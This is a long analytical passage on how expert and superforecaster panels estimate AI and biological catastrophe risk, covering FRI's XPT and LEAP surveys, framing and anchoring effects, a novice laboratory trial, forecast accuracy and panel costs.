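So the answers given as odds can't be treated as corrections to those given as percentages, and nobody knows which format gives better answers. FRI started a project led by Pavel Atanasov to test this on questions with known answers, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold up, or whether people do better on such questions by thinking hard or by answering quickly. FRI doesn't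 seem to have published the results. A format that helps people estimate deaths from bee stings, which have a historical frequency, might still not help them estimate AI risk.

### Would experts and superforecasters react as strongly?

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which hadn't thought much about this kind of framing when it designed the tournament. The employee expected a smaller effect on the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already held well-considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities than the public is.

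A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that even a small part of such an enormous effect could be very large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The experts' estimate would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters', instead of eight times as high. So if the groups differ in how sensitive they are to the format, the format could create or hide a disagreement between them, as well as shift both estimates.

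The XPT's data partly support the FRI employee, at least about superforecasters. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Nearly all of the AI experts gave figures for 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, so their answers are weaker evidence of how comfortable they are with small probabilities. These results don't show that the median superforecaster would have given the same answer in odds.

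Other surveys suggest that AI experts' forecasts also depend on wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could take over every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and of machines taking over every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both sets of answers, since earlier summaries showed only the ones about tasks. One of LEAP's authors has argued that automating tasks and automating occupations may be different. That may be true, but occupations are made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to believe.

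In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts found a median of 5% for human extinction from AI in general and 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by a failure to control AI. It seems odd that the more specific cause got the higher figure. Different people answered the two questions, though, and the gap may be due to chance. Many respondents chose either 5% or 10%, so a small shift in their answers could double the published median.

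### A share of the panel is not a probability

Wording can also make it unclear what a number means. The average expert expected that, at the end of 2030, 23% of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid-progress scenario as the best match for what had happened. FRI at first reported this figure as the chance of rapid progress.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, uses an example to show why the two differ. A slightly simpler version has a forecaster who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should expect is

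0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

That is her best answer if FRI scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal reports it does. If FRI scored them by the distance between forecast and result, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that is the more likely of the two outcomes, and 23% is not her best answer under either rule.

Conversely, if a forecaster with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%, she must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If she instead expects just 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer implies a chance of about 16%. The published average is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

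Some panellists probably didn't answer the question that FRI asked. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said that he had misread it. The answers are therefore a mixture of probabilities and predicted shares, and no later analysis can separate them because nobody knows how many others made the same mistake.

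FRI had a good reason for the indirect wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, so FRI couldn't score a direct forecast, but it can count votes. Karger also argued that someone too stubborn to judge AI fairly may still predict accurately what his colleagues will say. But as titotal replied, a forecast that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone unsure about AI or someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly, then adding questions about the vote that FRI can score. This seems clearly better and would take panellists only a little longer.

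The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and titotal accepts that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. Karger complained that critics had focused on it even though several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. But the affected question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and it produced the sort of number that people quote.

### Where the slowest scenario starts

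Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even LEAP's slow scenario describes a lot of progress by the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes. LEAP offered no scenario in which progress stalls, so panellists may have taken the slow one as the least progress that could reasonably happen, and raised their expectations.

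One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Panellists disagreed about how demanding the scenario was, because some thought AI had already reached it. The author also said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the results would follow.

Bouchard's objection looks weaker now where it concerns software. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028. But the options panellists are shown can influence their answers even if those options turn out to be realistic. To measure that influence, FRI would have to give some panellists a different lowest scenario and compare the answers.

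The missing scenario also limits how readers can use LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, but AI keeps improving in that scenario too, so someone who expects AI to stall this decade can't use the figure.

### Earlier estimates in the briefing

XPT participants received background material that included earlier estimates of each risk. According to a reader of FRI's report, the estimates for AI were 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The experts' median was also close to 5%, and the reader doubted that this was a coincidence. The reader suggested that the experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from that figure, while the superforecasters were better at resisting its influence.

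The participants' first, private forecasts are consistent with this. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 6%, close to the listed estimates, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%, a tenth of the most common listed estimate, 5%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38% by the end of the tournament. If the list did pull the experts towards 5%, its effect was strongest at the start, before anyone had argued with them.

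But the experts may have known these numbers already. About 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the reader noted that most of the listed estimates came from that movement. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Removing Ord's estimate from the briefing would not have changed that expert's forecast.

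Earlier estimates can also hold a forecast down. A participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought many others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it. If so, removing the list of estimates would have raised some forecasts and lowered others, and the median might have moved either way.

Ord was also estimating the chance of a broader event than XPT participants were. His 1 in 10 is for an existential catastrophe, which humanity could survive, whereas they were forecasting extinction. Participants who moved towards his figure were therefore using an estimate for a more likely event.

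The FRI employee's argument about percentages and odds also applies to the list, because people with settled views have less reason to adopt someone else's number. But the tournament's prizes gave participants a reason to do so, because reciprocal scoring rewards giving extra weight to any figure that everyone has read. Even a participant with no psychological tendency to anchor could have moved towards 5% to win money.

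FRI could have measured the list's effect by leaving the list out of half the briefings. But FRI seems to have given everyone the same background, so the size of the effect is unknown. In later studies, Halstead and Righetti removed their own probabilities from the briefing on computer worms, whereas the people who reviewed Righetti's report on bioterrorism had probably seen his estimates. The reviewers' median for the baseline risk was 0.1% a year, and his was 0.15%. The published numbers don't show whether his estimate influenced theirs.

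### What a laboratory trial changed

New evidence ought to change a panel's estimates, and one study measured how much it did. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) and producing a virus by inserting DNA into human cells. The novices got all the materials but very little instruction. Active Site randomly assigned some to use only the internet, while the others could also use several language models from that summer, some with their biological safeguards removed.

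Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three tasks. The median forecast was 12% for the group with only the internet and 27% for the group with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%.

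Those percentages are five people out of 76 and four out of 77. The trial is therefore strong evidence that far fewer than 27% of novices could do the work with the language models of the time. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models helped, because a standard 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to nearly 3. That range includes the 2.25 implied by the median forecasts.

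FRI also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

Only 26 of the 65 forecasters (40%) lowered their estimates, although FRI wrote in its summary that most did. Nine raised theirs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven among the 35 who changed their minds less than 1% of the time. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best reacted in much the same way as the rest. Six lowered their estimates, eight kept them the same and one went higher, and the group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

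A small change seems reasonable, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a trained scientist, and the trial tested neither. The trial also used models that would be about three years old by 2028. The panel still expected slow improvement from newer models. Its median forecast was that if the trial were repeated with them, 7% of the group with language models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

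FRI then asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had turned out differently. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without them, the median estimated chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in success roughly doubled the estimated risk. In the real trial, the success rate with language models was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had expected, and the estimate fell by a third. The two responses are fairly consistent, because the risk unrelated to AI limits how far good news about AI can lower the total.

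Stronger evidence might have a larger effect. In FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics said their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to about 1% if an independent body found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and the increase is their own prediction of how they would react.

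### Did the panel learn, or conform?

The estimates in the Active Site survey also moved closer together. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower in the second round, and FRI concluded that the extra information had helped build consensus.

By then the forecasters had seen the results of the trial and one another's forecasts. The results could have corrected some people's mistakes about how easy laboratory work is. Seeing the other forecasts could have moved people towards the middle even if they had learned nothing about biology. Some of the convergence might have happened without either, since a control group's answers in RAND's 1964 experiment converged without feedback. The 12 people who dropped out could also have held more extreme views than those who stayed.

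FRI could separate these causes by showing one group of forecasters the results, a second group other people's forecasts, a third both, and a fourth neither. Without such a comparison, readers judging how uncertain a panel is should look at its first, private estimates as well as its last ones. The fall in the median is easier to interpret, because seeing other people's forecasts mostly pulls high and low answers towards the middle, and there is no obvious reason it would lower the median.

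### Showing the panel the developer's figure

No AI panel seems to have tested how seeing a developer's own estimate affects its members' estimates. Experiments in other professions suggest that experience would not prevent them from being influenced. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Arizona to inspect a house and value it. The agents received the same information except for the asking price. Those who saw a higher price gave higher valuations, though most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. According to a later account by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the difference between the valuations was about 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of the property market.

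Even an obviously irrelevant number can have this effect. In an experiment that Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice before choosing a sentence in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 chose about five. The sentence therefore rose by about half a month for each extra point on the dice.

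Suppose a panel that hasn't seen the developer's figure would put some risk at 1%, and the developer says 0.01%. The panellists see the developer's figure first and move part of the way towards it. If they think in ratios, as people often seem to do with quantities that span many orders of magnitude, the results are:

| Weight panellists give to the developer's figure | Panel's published estimate | Apparent gap |
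|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 times |
| 25% | 0.32% | 32 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 75% | 0.03% | 3 times |

With a weight of 50%, about the same pull as in the dice experiment, a hundredfold disagreement looks like a tenfold one. The panel's range would also shrink. If its members' own estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, the published ones would run from 0.03% to 0.3%. A regulator would see a panel whose members mostly agreed with one another and were fairly close to the company, even though their own estimates were far apart and far from the company's.

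The effect would be very different if panellists averaged the percentages themselves. If the panel's own estimate was 1% and the developer said 0.01%, equal weighting would give about 0.5%, so the developer's low figure would do little harm. A high figure would do much more harm, because a developer's 1% would raise a panel estimate of 0.01% fiftyfold. The asking prices and sentences in the experiments didn't differ by factors of a hundred, so the experiments can't show which kind of averaging people use for very small probabilities. Panellists who distrust the company might even move away from its figure.

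Some movement towards the developer's figure would be sensible. Unlike a roll of the dice, which contains no information about a crime, a developer's estimate may reflect tests that outsiders haven't seen. But whoever reads the panel's report will probably take the developer's figure into account again. If a regulator takes the geometric mean of the developer's 0.01% and the panel's already influenced 0.1%, the result is about 0.03%. The regulator believes the developer's figure has half the weight, when it has three-quarters. A panel can avoid this by recording its estimates before it sees the developer's, so that the regulator can decide how much to trust each.

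Hiding a company's numerical estimate from panellists may not be enough, because its risk report may also call the danger "very low". Panellists who read this before they answer have in effect seen the company's estimate, even if each would translate the words into a different percentage. To remove the estimate but keep the evidence, someone would have to delete such ratings from the documents, along with any sentence that reveals them.

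FRI or a regulator could measure the effect by showing the developer's figure to a randomly chosen half of a panel. If opinions varied as widely as in the first Active Site survey, the experiment would need about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold shift in estimates toward the figure, and about 400 to detect a threefold shift. The figure could therefore strongly influence a typical panel of 20 or 30 without anyone being able to tell from its answers.

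## How accurate have panels been, and whose estimates deserve more weight?

Superforecasters and domain experts have been about equally accurate on the questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters did so by more. But the forecasters who were most accurate over two or three years gave much the same estimates of long-run risk as the least accurate, so we can't yet use their records to decide whose estimates for 2100 to believe.

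### The first 38 answers

Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, covering AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. For AI, it gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

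| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, though that estimate is uncertain.

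The ratios in the table may exaggerate how much the groups disagreed. If the figures are chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, and the forecasts follow a bell curve, moving the curve up by 0.6 standard deviations is enough to raise 9.7% to 24.6%. One group could therefore give the actual result more than twice the probability the other did, even if their central forecasts were close, as they were for 2030.

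Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Specialists expected more from the technology than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which led to smaller errors on AI and larger ones on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their subject as well as knowledge of it.

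Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Chance could easily explain this difference. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that continues the recent trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would be useless as a warning of AI catastrophe, because it gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero and would score perfectly every year until one happened.

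Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which would lift an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. The median also couldn't correct the error that most participants shared on the AI benchmarks.

### How much credit do the experts deserve on AI?

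A reader who began by trusting both groups equally on AI progress could use Bayes' theorem to revise that view, multiplying the odds in the experts' favour by the ratio in the table's last column for each result. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts.

But the four results are closely related, because similar language models did well on all of them. If the reader counts them as a single surprise and takes the geometric mean of the ratios, the odds favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1. That deserves some weight, but another surprise in the opposite direction could cancel it.

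An earlier experiment gave a similar result. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

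The experts' lead had largely disappeared by 2026, when LEAP's superforecasters expected some milestones slightly sooner than its experts did. Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes, though somewhat later than the experts.

### LEAP's record so far

LEAP is too recent to have many resolved questions, but AI has already overtaken some of its forecasts. In its fourth wave, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

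One reader of that summary pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and developers had tested several models, so luck could account for some of the jump. But FRI's question was about the best score, so the forecast of 14% was still too low.

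In the eighth wave, participants forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

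These results and the virology test, which AI passed at least five years before most biosecurity panellists expected, suggest that panels underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests. But forecasts that are too slow tend to be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too fast. Suppose a panel gives 2030 as the median date for ten milestones, and half arrive earlier and half later. By late 2026 an observer might have seen three arrive early but couldn't yet have seen any arrive late, so the panel would look biased even though it wasn't.

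The XPT's benchmark questions largely avoid this problem because they were about scores at a fixed date, and those forecasts were also too low. Forecasters therefore do seem to underestimate how well AI models will perform on tests. They don't necessarily underestimate what people can do with AI, since most forecasters expected language models to help novices in the laboratory trial much more than they did.

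LEAP's members also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. In the fourth wave, a quarter of superforecasters expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. FRI plans to find out which panellists were most accurate on questions like this and what they believe about other subjects. That could be more useful than comparing experts with superforecasters, because views vary widely within each group.

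### Do better forecasters see less danger?

Superforecasters in the XPT were no more accurate than experts on the resolved questions. The XPT's data therefore don't support the common argument that superforecasters' lower estimates of AI catastrophe are more likely to be right because superforecasters are better forecasters than experts.

FRI also looked for the pattern among individuals. It divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

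In the XPT, accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates of long-run risk, so their accuracy doesn't help us choose between the superforecasters' low figure and the experts' high one. If the accurate forecasters had mostly given lower estimates than the inaccurate ones, the low figure would probably be closer to the truth. The opposite pattern would have favored the high figure.

A weak link between accuracy and risk estimates could still exist, because thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely and a correlation among 169 people must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If half of the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, and FRI would probably miss it. But a correlation of 0.2 would explain only 4% of the variation in risk estimates, so it would be a poor reason to choose one group's figure over the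 other's.

Even a strong link might not hold for forecasts as far ahead as 2100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study, led by Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But when XPT participants made their forecasts, 2100 was nearly 100 times as far away as 300 days.

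Some other forecasters with excellent records give higher estimates of AI catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster. A comment on FRI's announcement of the XPT names the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, all of whom did well in another forecasting contest. The commenter admits that this is a tiny sample, and that shared social circles might explain both their success and their high estimates. Still, these examples make it hard to argue that forecasting skill reliably leads to low estimates.

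### Questions that couldn't separate the two sides

FRI had hoped the short-run questions would provide early signs of who was right about the long run. But experts and superforecasters often gave the same short-run forecasts while disagreeing strongly about existential risks, as Avital Morris explains in a post written with FRI. When FRI compared the participants most and least worried about AI, it also found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Better measurement of skill wouldn't fix this problem.

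If worried and sceptical participants both give some result a 40% chance, the result can't favour either side. If the worried participants say 45% and the sceptics say 40%, a reader who began by trusting both equally should put only 53% of their trust in the worried side after the result occurs. A panel could answer hundreds of such questions and learn a lot about who forecasts well but almost nothing about whose view of AI catastrophe is right.

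Morris proposes paying people to write good questions as well as to answer them. Participants would also agree in advance which results would change their long-run estimates, so that they couldn't later dismiss an awkward result as irrelevant. This depends on finding questions that divide the two sides, and FRI's later adversarial collaboration found few strong ones.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

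The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

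This would be good evidence for the lower figures if people who predict their colleagues' forecasts well also predict events well. Some evidence suggests that they do over short periods. But superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from knowing one another's views.

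The scoring may also favour people with low estimates. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. If the group's median is 0.38%, a guess of 0% is off by 0.38 percentage points, while a guess of 5% is off by 4.62. Unless the organisers measure errors as ratios, a pessimist can score much worse than an optimist, regardless of what either knows about AI.

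The two findings about skill are compatible. Suppose the ability to predict people has a correlation of 0.4 with the ability to predict events, and a correlation of 0.3 with giving low risk estimates. If nothing else connects predicting events with giving low estimates, the correlation between those two would be 0.12, too small for FRI to detect reliably among 169 people. The result for predicting people is therefore slight evidence for the lower estimates, but much weaker evidence than the fourfold differences suggest.

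### Who took part, and who left

FRI recruited experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists and asked applicants to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts then assessed applicants' publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements.

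The 80 experts FRI chose included 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in general long-run risks. The experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

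People who think extinction is nearly impossible rarely spend their careers trying to prevent it, so this way of recruiting probably raised the experts' median. That doesn't mean the median is too high, because some people may have joined the movement after studying the evidence and finding it alarming. But many of the 32 AI specialists have similar friends and reading habits, so their estimates provide less evidence than 32 independent estimates would.

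At dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, about 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters would have stayed to the end. One reader of the results suggested that joining was a stranger choice for experts than for superforecasters, who already see tournaments as a normal way to spend time. The experts who stayed might therefore be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of equally busy academics from other fields.

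Dropout can change a median without anyone changing their mind. If the less worried half of a panel leaves, the new median is what used to be the 75th percentile. However, the experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% during the XPT, so if dropout raised it, something else lowered it by more.

Participants also complained about one another's efforts. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and thought most others had written their notes hastily. Another recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction impossible unless God decided to end the world. Someone else saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

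Some of these participants doubted that FRI had been strict about whom it called a superforecaster. FRI recruited its superforecasters with Good Judgment, a company that employs people with proven records, so this criticism may be mistaken. In any case, a panel can check automatically for contradictions like the one about 2030 and 2050, and ask people to correct them before publication.

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, reviewed the XPT report in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The reviewers wanted more statistical measures and tests. After a journal published a version of the report, The Unjournal had an AI model, Claude 4.5, compare the versions. Claude concluded that some changes might reflect the reviews but that several major suggestions, including the one about statistics,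 had led to no changes. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the reviewers might be wrong and invited the researchers to respond.

More statistics might not have made the long-run estimates much more trustworthy. FRI published 95% confidence intervals for its medians, and readers noticed how narrow they were. For superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper limit was only twice the lower one. But such an interval measures how much the median might change if FRI recruited different superforecasters, so it could be narrow even if superforecasters in general were far from the truth.

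### Choosing the weights

Some readers still need a single number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for instance, treats the XPT as "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, while acknowledging that experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. Anyone who combines the groups' figures has to decide how much weight to give each, and the best weights depend on the forecasting question.

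Where experts and superforecasters differ on AI capabilities, the experts deserve somewhat more weight, and two to one seems defensible. The XPT's AI results alone would justify slightly more than that, but the specialists' worse climate forecasts and the superforecasters' recent improvement are reasons for caution. In practice the weights may hardly matter, because any weighted average of the two forecasts, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, gives almost the same answer. It matters more to compare both forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend, and to allow for the likelihood that both underestimate the pace of progress.

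The risk of misuse depends on several different questions, so giving each group a single weight makes little sense. A panel needn't guess whether AI can pass a virology test, because people can run the test. Whether a government or terrorist group would want to launch an attack is closer to the political questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Superforecasters also came closest in the laboratory trial, though one trial isn't enough to show that they understand laboratory work better than virologists do. Equal weights seem reasonable for the remaining steps until more trials have results.

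For catastrophe, the evidence gives no good reason to favour either group. Some people argue that superforecasters should count for more because an AI takeover would involve a political and military struggle, which software specialists aren't especially qualified to predict. Others reply that superforecasters rely on comparisons with past events, and that AI offers few good ones. Both arguments are plausible, and neither has a record of correct forecasts behind it. Equal weights are therefore a convention, and a panel that uses them should publish the separate medians too. The XPT's 12% and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 combine as follows:

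| Experts' share of the weight | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| One-half | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Two-thirds | 8.7% | 6.7% |

Replacing the XPT's experts with LEAP's, whose median was 5%, would lower the equally weighted arithmetic mean from 7.1% to 3.6%. That is a bigger change than any in the table from varying the experts' weight between one-third and two-thirds. For getting a better estimate, the choice of experts therefore probably matters more than how much weight they get.

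The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely. Either result would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill 800 million people.

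## What does a panel cost, how long does it take, and can it be automated?

If 30 people each spent 12 hours judging one AI model at $150 an hour, their fees would come to $54,000, and the exercise would probably take about three months. Language models can imitate a panel of experts in about eleven minutes for less than $100. The models' answers are close to those of human experts on some questions and several times higher or lower on others. Nobody knows the true answer to most of these questions, so a simulated panel that matches a human one may only be reproducing its mistakes.

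### What funders have paid

Public information about costs is patchy. Most of it comes from grant announcements, which give a total and a purpose but don't separate participants' fees from staff salaries.

Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a project whose description matches FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration. If the average hours were the same as the medians (80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group), the 22 participants spent about 1,220 hours in all, and the grant comes to $123 per participant hour. The grant would also have to cover FRI's staff, unless FRI had other funding for them.

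A second grant, of $1,071,000 over two years, was for a panel of AI experts that is almost certainly LEAP, though the Open Philanthropy announcement doesn't name it. Over 24 monthly surveys, that is about $45,000 a survey, or $130 for each of the 339 experts whom Murphy and colleagues describe. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public, and FRI may have added some of its general funding, so the true cost per survey could be well above $45,000. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's wider work, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists a further $10.08 million over three years. A standing panel still seems cheap per answer, mainly because the organisers recruit people once and then keep asking them questions.

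The only specific award for the XPT is a $75,000 prize that Open Philanthropy gave FRI for writing up the results, which is a poor guide to the cost of running the tournament. Participants' time gives a rough estimate. FRI asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, so 169 people would have spent 6,000 to 8,100 hours if they had all worked the minimum. At $150 an hour, that would cost $0.9 million to $1.2 million. FRI probably paid much less, since about half of the experts dropped out and the tournament relied on prizes.

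Nuclear regulators have run far larger exercises. For a study of severe accidents at five American power plants, published in 1990, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Lorenz and Fritz describe the study's scale but not its cost. They say that experts on a Delphi panel may charge several hundred dollars an hour, which suggests that $150 is low. A nuclear regulator can use the results for a long time because a plant runs for decades, whereas the results of a panel on an AI model may be out of date within months.

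### Slower than the models they judge

Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, including preparation and analysis. Recent panels on AI have taken about that long or longer. Saeri and colleagues needed up to three months just to collect three rounds of answers, and the two waves of Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms spanned about half a year.

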